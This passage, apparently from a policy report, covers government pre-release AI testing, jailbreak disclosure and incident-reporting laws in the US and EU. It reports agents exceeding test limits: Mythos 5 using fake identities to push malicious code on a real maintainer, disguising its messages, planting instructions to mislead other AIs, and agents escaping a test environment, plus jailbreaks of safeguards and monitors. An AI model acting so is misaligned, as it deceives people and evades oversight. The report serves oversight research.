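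According to NIST, the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They allow testing in classified settings, and NIST says they are flexible enough for CAISI to respond quickly as AI advances. NIST did not say how long before a release CAISI gets a model, whether CAISI may publish results without the developer's consent, or how either side can end an agreement.

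UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows. The institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It publishes a good deal under its own name, so outsiders know more about its results than about CAISI's.

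### From early access to feedback

An evaluation starts when a developer gives the institute access to a model, sometimes while the model is still in development. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI a version with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can measure the model's full abilities.

Specialists from other parts of the government can then join the testing. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), where experts from several agencies regularly give feedback. In a classified setting, a weapons expert can compare a model's answers with secret information, which a private evaluator usually can't do. This access is probably the strongest reason for governments to do some of the testing themselves.

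The institute reports what it finds to the developer, which decides what to change. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Readers cannot tell from this count how many weaknesses CAISI found or whether a developer ever delayed a release because of one.

UK AISI publishes some of its scores. In May, it reported how a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No model had completed the second range before. Security firms can use such scores to judge how soon attackers might have similar abilities.

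### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented CAISI test concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked. The team then attacked the released version in July 2025.

CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, they would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent could use during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it later got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time.

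CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It published an account on 12 September, about two months after the test, that gave the attack's consequences and success rate but not enough detail to repeat it.

This is close to how coordinated disclosure should work. The finder and the developer already had a relationship, and part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which are easier to fix than jailbreaks.

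In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anybody had exploited the flaws before CAISI found them, or whether CAISI or OpenAI warned other companies that sell similar agents. A competitor reading the account in September would have learned that this kind of combined attack was possible, but it might have needed the technical details to test its own product properly.

### Tests of safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning text of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

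The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws, including universal jailbreaks of the monitoring systems. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced bans and how it trained its classifiers.

By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker's account before the attacker finished. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI chose what to publish about the work, and the conclusion depends on how reliably OpenAI bans such accounts.

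In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with information about its classifiers (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). SecureWorld reports that CAISI found ways past Anthropic's safeguards and that the company then fixed the weaknesses.

UK AISI's 2026 results suggest that skilled testers can still get past strong safeguards quickly. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the institute also jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, and extended the jailbreak within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

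Yet in June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The testers, who included the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on it in total. The two accounts are compatible if UK AISI's jailbreak worked on only a limited range of requests. But someone who read only the June statement might conclude that UK AISI had found very little, although the statement did acknowledge that narrow jailbreaks were possible on every model in the industry.

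### The July 2026 incident

Testing a model without safeguards can also endanger people outside the test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The data came from a cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

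UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to its *Incident Report*, models went beyond the limits of the test in ten runs and took 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted instructions meant to mislead other AI systems. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

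The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of actual harm. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

UK AISI also accepted some responsibility for the model's behaviour. Its instructions did not forbid the models to deceive people or use the internet for attacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the model couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the model also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

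The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had already told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. It also approached other affected parties and asked METR for an independent review. This account is much more specific than developers' misuse reports, which tend to use phrases such as "relevant authorities". The institute also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

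In its first public response, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in drawing attention to the test, as UK AISI did in drawing attention to the model. Both had a point, because a stricter network would have stopped the model from reaching anyone, and a better-behaved model would not have tried to deceive people.

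Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed UK AISI's incident alongside three of the company's own, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In those three, a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Anthropic acknowledged that both security failures and the models' behaviour had contributed to the incidents.

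### Two reports on one event

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group could read versions without sensitive information. The two teams discussed their findings, so their reports are not fully independent. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts.

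During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this explained the attack. In a simulation without internet access, the researchers recreated the situation just before the attack. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be acceptable.

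With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run where it was left to continue. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. So a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task.

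They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
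| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because in 89% of runs the model described the results of its actions as fabricated in its reasoning. It may behave differently with real internet access.

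The results also add to what Anthropic had disclosed. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but noted that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Technical limits that cut some of Opus 4.8's runs short may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer's general assessment can evidently miss a large difference in one kind of task, which is a good reason for others to test the model too.

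*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers all nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic judged the model's conduct severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

The two organisations disagreed about why newer Claude models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which was responsible. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only during the test.

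An earlier Anthropic assessment also found an improvement, but a smaller one. According to Ticong, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The scenarios and definitions differed from UK AISI's, so the percentages aren't comparable. But someone who saw only the 0.3% figure would think much better of Mythos 5.1 than someone who saw only the 30% figure.

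UK AISI can't settle the disagreement alone because it doesn't know how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic knows, but it benefits if people credit its training. Publishing two reports at least made the disagreement visible, whereas compromise wording in a joint report might have hidden it.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It followed months of reported debate between administration officials worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and others worried about overregulation. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to a draft *Politico* published on 22 May.

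The order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their models. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, this access could last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. If Anthropic followed the framework, for example, officials could see a new Mythos model before the security firms in Project Glasswing did.

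The framework applies to "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold. Agencies are to identify these models through a classified benchmarking process, according to Converge Digest's *President Trump Orders AI Cybersecurity Push*. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

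The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work, although NIST had described CAISI a month earlier as industry's main point of contact for testing. Two sets of testers could ask a developer for the same model unless the agencies agree to share access and results.

Section 2(d) of the order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury leads it, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists its tasks:

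- coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't get in each other's way
- discover vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real
- decide which ones need fixing first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

A clearinghouse could help with the problems that Glasswing ran into. If several companies use AI to scan the same software, the clearinghouse could remove duplicate and false reports before they reach the volunteers who maintain that software.

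However, the clearinghouse is for flaws in ordinary software, not jailbreaks. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, found a flaw in a program that controls water pumps. The clearinghouse could confirm the flaw, contact the program's maker and help water companies get the patch. It would have no obvious role in telling other AI developers about the jailbreak that made Heron reveal the flaw.

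The order also requires CISA to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems and to help others get AI security tools, including covered frontier models. The intended users include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

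Most of the work was due within 30 to 60 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. Public sources don't show whether the agencies met it or how much of the clearinghouse is operating. Agencies may have done some of the work in secret, particularly the benchmarking. But hospitals and software maintainers need to know how to reach the clearinghouse before they can use it, so that information needs to be public.

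### Secrecy, power and goodwill

Confidential testing has advantages. Developers would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model that has no safeguards if the results might soon appear in the press. Nuclear weapons experts also can't explain in public why a model's answer was wrong. In the ChatGPT Agent test, a private report quickly led to a fix.

But these reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. CAISI could say which models it had tested, how many serious weaknesses it had found and how many the developers had fixed, without describing any attack. It could also publish its general methods. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's evaluations are thorough. Diana Kelley, security chief at the AI security company Noma Security, told SecureWorld that reviews need "clear, consistent frameworks" and must not become a "checkbox exercise".

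These agreements do not state that either institute can stop a release. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release and how. The published cases show developers fixing flaws, but none shows a developer postponing or cancelling a model because of an institute's findings.

The government can still act in other ways. In June it used export control law to restrict Fable 5, although it had helped test the model's safeguards before launch. In its statement on the restriction, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A testing agreement that explained what happens after a serious finding would partly meet that standard, even without a new law.

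Taking part in tests doesn't protect a developer from other parts of the government. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk despite the company's work with CAISI, according to CIO Dive. The designation came after Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. It gives companies less reason to expect goodwill in return for cooperation, although it didn't result from a failed CAISI test.

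CAISI's position is also insecure. It has no permanent basis in law, and the administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days because of concerns about his ties to Anthropic. Developers may hesitate to share their most sensitive models with an office whose leadership and instructions can change so quickly.

The British institute has a different problem, because the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision worried British officials, though the Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

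Anthropic's reason is unclear. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, which might explain the decision, but Ticong points out that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The release came only weeks after the institute's report on the July incident, but no public evidence links the report to the decision.

UK AISI later got access to Mythos 5.1 and included it, with the cyber classifiers switched off, among the eight models in its October report. But it missed the period before release, when a developer can still change the safeguards without disrupting customers. Nothing in a voluntary arrangement prevents this from happening again, possibly with a model that has a more serious problem.

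The agreements also give no clear route for findings from outsiders. If an independent researcher or a rival company tells an official about a jailbreak, somebody has to check whether it works and how much it matters. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process for handling these reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, inform the rest of the government and decide what to publish. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. CAISI already has some of what it would need, including access to five developers' models and experts from several agencies.

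## What the law requires developers to report

For a little over a year, the US government required developers to hand over the kind of information that CAISI now gets by agreement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to impose this duty on companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whether or not anyone had been harmed, these companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft, the results of their red-team tests and anything they had done to improve those results.

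In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. Since then, no general federal law has required developers to give the government their red-team results, and the June 2026 order relies on them to share the results voluntarily. The remaining duties come from California, New York and the European Union.

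### The three laws

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
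| Trigger | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer | Much as in California | Death or other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
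| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No protection in the Act itself | General EU whistleblower law applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation; accounts differ on later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

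The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
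- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

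The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it asks what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's other tools, but it counts other AI models among those tools. In the earlier example, two older models could find four of the six weaknesses that Heron revealed. Anthropic's method would discount those four, while SB 53 would exclude them only if they were also available from a source that isn't such a model.

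California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The office or the state's attorney general can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The office must publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027.

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

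New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the amendments brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and it might argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the New York law, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72-hour deadline.

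According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state can pass reports on, and developers can amend them if they learn more later. Being able to amend makes the short deadline easier to meet, since a first report can be incomplete. New York's new office can also make rules, for example to require follow-up reports.

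Accounts of the maximum penalties differ. BillTrack50 lists $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists $1 million per violation. Private citizens have no right to sue under the law, so only the state can enforce it, according to IRMI.

The EU's AI Act expressly requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

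The Code also requires a Model Report for each new model. In it, the developer describes the risks it assessed, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model in the EU. It can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version.

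Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission can fine developers that break the Act. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger power than either American state has under its reporting law.

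### One jailbreak under the three laws

Suppose Heron's own developer finds a problem first. A few weeks before release, its staff discover a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons. They tell nobody outside the company, and nobody is harmed.

The developer doesn't have to report this as an incident under any of the three laws. California's closest category, deception, covers a model that deceives its developer, but here a user deceives the model. New York's definition is much the same. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm or disruption, and nobody has broken into the developer's systems.

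The jailbreak may still appear in other documents.

| | Incident report | Where the jailbreak may appear | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, large developer | No | Public summary of risk assessments | Anyone |
| California, smaller developer | No | Nowhere | – |
| New York, from 2027 | No | Public transparency report | Anyone |
| EU, developer that signed the Code | No | Model Report | The AI Office |
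| EU, developer that did not sign | No | Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | No | Red-team results | The federal government |

In California, a large developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The law doesn't set a level of detail, so a sentence about weaknesses that the company found and addressed might be enough. The developer can remove passages to protect its trade secrets, its security or the public if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. A smaller developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

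SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Heron's developer could probably get away with saying very little about the jailbreak, but it would take a legal risk if it announced that its testers had found none. The rule protects the public from false launch announcements like this only if somebody later learns what the testers found.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring disclosure. A developer that has signed the Code would struggle to justify accepting the remaining biological risk without mentioning a universal jailbreak it hadn't fixed. A jailbreak it had fixed might take up one line among hundreds of test results. The developer has to update the report if a jailbreak found after release seriously undermines its original reasoning. California requires a new summary only when the developer releases a new or substantially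 modified model.

The AI Office in Brussels might therefore learn about a jailbreak in an American model that no American official knows about, unless the developer also tells CAISI voluntarily. The AI Office has to keep trade secrets confidential, which limits what it can pass on. None of the three laws requires the developer to warn other companies whose models may have the same weakness. If the developer doesn't offer Heron in the EU at all, it doesn't have to report anything to the AI Office.

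### Where to set the threshold

Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a report for every universal jailbreak, but officials might then receive more reports than they could read. FAR.AI's study alone would have generated nearly 700 reports about two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Officials could accept one report for the whole batch, but they would still have to work out which jailbreaks posed a new danger.

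A high threshold avoids this problem but misses events that could easily have ended badly. In July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived the project's maintainer. Nobody was hurt, and California's SB 53 probably did not require a report, since its deception category covers only models that deceive their own developer. The law also counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, which ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, looks like a loss of control, but OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

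Both events became public anyway because UK AISI and OpenAI disclosed them. The law matters more when a developer would prefer not to disclose, and in that case officials learn very little under California's definition.

Even a carefully chosen reporting threshold can take years to settle. In 2022, the US passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later, and raises the same concern about the phrase "critical safety incident".

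Regular summaries are a more promising way to tell governments about jailbreaks than individual incident reports. Large developers in California already send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. A similar summary could give the number of universal jailbreaks that staff and outsiders found, the subjects they concerned and how many remained unfixed. Officials could ask for details of the few that seemed most dangerous, and nobody would have to decide within 72 hours whether a jailbreak counted as an incident. The summaries would arrive too late to help in an emergency, so they could only supplement incident reports.

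### What employees may report

When the law doesn't require a developer to report a jailbreak, officials may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on what it has done in response.

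If Heron's developer planned to release the model without fixing the biological jailbreak, a member of its safety team could probably report the plan to a federal authority such as CAISI under this protection. A minor jailbreak would not be serious enough to qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations.

SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who gave information without permission to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the developer. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals brought this situation to public attention, although the facts remain contested. SB 53's whistleblower rules also don't cover the evaluators themselves, because lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before it passed.

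New York dropped whistleblower protection and mandatory outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's whistleblower directive covers a wider group, including contractors' staff, but it protects only people who report violations of the law. A jailbreak is not itself a violation, though hiding one from the AI Office could be.

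### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have basic duties, including reporting incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual outside audit. The strictest rules would apply to developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that these rules would cover about five companies.

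The bill copies California's list of critical safety incidents but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. A developer would have to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but the harmless jailbreak of Heron would still not count as a critical safety incident.

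But the government could learn of the jailbreak from an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and give it unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. It would also have to report within seven days if new information showed that a favourable finding no longer held, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

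These rules would solve one of the main problems with today's evaluation agreements, which give findings no clear route to officials. Under the bill, a developer could redact the public version of a report, but officials could read the original.

The standard evaluators would apply is less convincing. Risk control would be "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Evaluators have no agreed way to estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack, let alone to compare it with the value of faster medical research. Two competent evaluators could examine the same jailbreak and reach opposite conclusions. The bill leaves the rules for assessments to the Commerce Department, so the quality of assessments would depend heavily on how good those rules were.

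The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, but the secretary would have to give written reasons and state the conditions for lifting it.

Congressman Jay Obernolte's office argues that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models, and that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Companies would face fewer conflicting deadlines, but states could no longer require reports that Congress had not anticipated. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that independent audits, now a central part of the federal proposal, had been the main feature distinguishing a bill in Illinois.

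The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The November elections may have improved the prospects of a federal standard, although Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, doesn't expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

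### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

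Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the evaluator concluded that the danger existed, but under Anthropic's draft they would start when the evaluator completed its assessment. An evaluator that found a serious jailbreak in the second week of a three-month review could therefore wait until the end of the review to report it under Anthropic's draft.

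The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

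*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft would require a court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model.

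Anthropic calls the proposals sensible and says it has advocated them openly since June. A court hearing would also guard against sudden restrictions like the one the company faced over Fable 5. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, sees this as the problem. He thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

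The concern about arbitrary government action is reasonable, but it doesn't justify letting evaluators certify themselves, since Congress could require a court hearing soon after an emergency order and still license evaluators. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research.

The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If it passed, any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim both report that after the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

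### Microsoft's call for compulsory testing

Neither bill would require every new frontier model to go to a government laboratory before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for this in December, at least for the models that define the frontier. Microsoft argues that such models may have new and poorly understood abilities, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. It cites the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months as a reason to act quickly. It also wants legislation letting governments respond in stages, starting with demands for information and more testing and ending, if necessary, with limits on access to computing power.

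A rule limited to the "true frontier" might apply mainly to Microsoft's competitors and to the companies whose models Microsoft resells. Microsoft's argument about sensitive data is still good.

The present agreements allow a developer to leave out a government tester, as Anthropic did with UK AISI before releasing Mythos 5.1. Compulsory testing would prevent this, but an American law would guarantee access only for American testers, and they would need enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing in which the agency could not block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a rule would have little effect unless CAISI could test every new model in time. Without the deadline, a shortage of government staff could delay a safe product for months.

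Microsoft also separates compulsory reports of critical incidents from protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs. Heron's jailbreak would fall under protected sharing. The developer could tell officials about it without accepting that an incident had occurred, which would remove one reason for its lawyers to advise silence.

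## How a jailbreak report led to export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and a day later the government restricted the model. No law required Amazon to report the jailbreak, and nobody is known to have been harmed by it. Amazon resells Claude, competes with it, and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

### From release to shutdown

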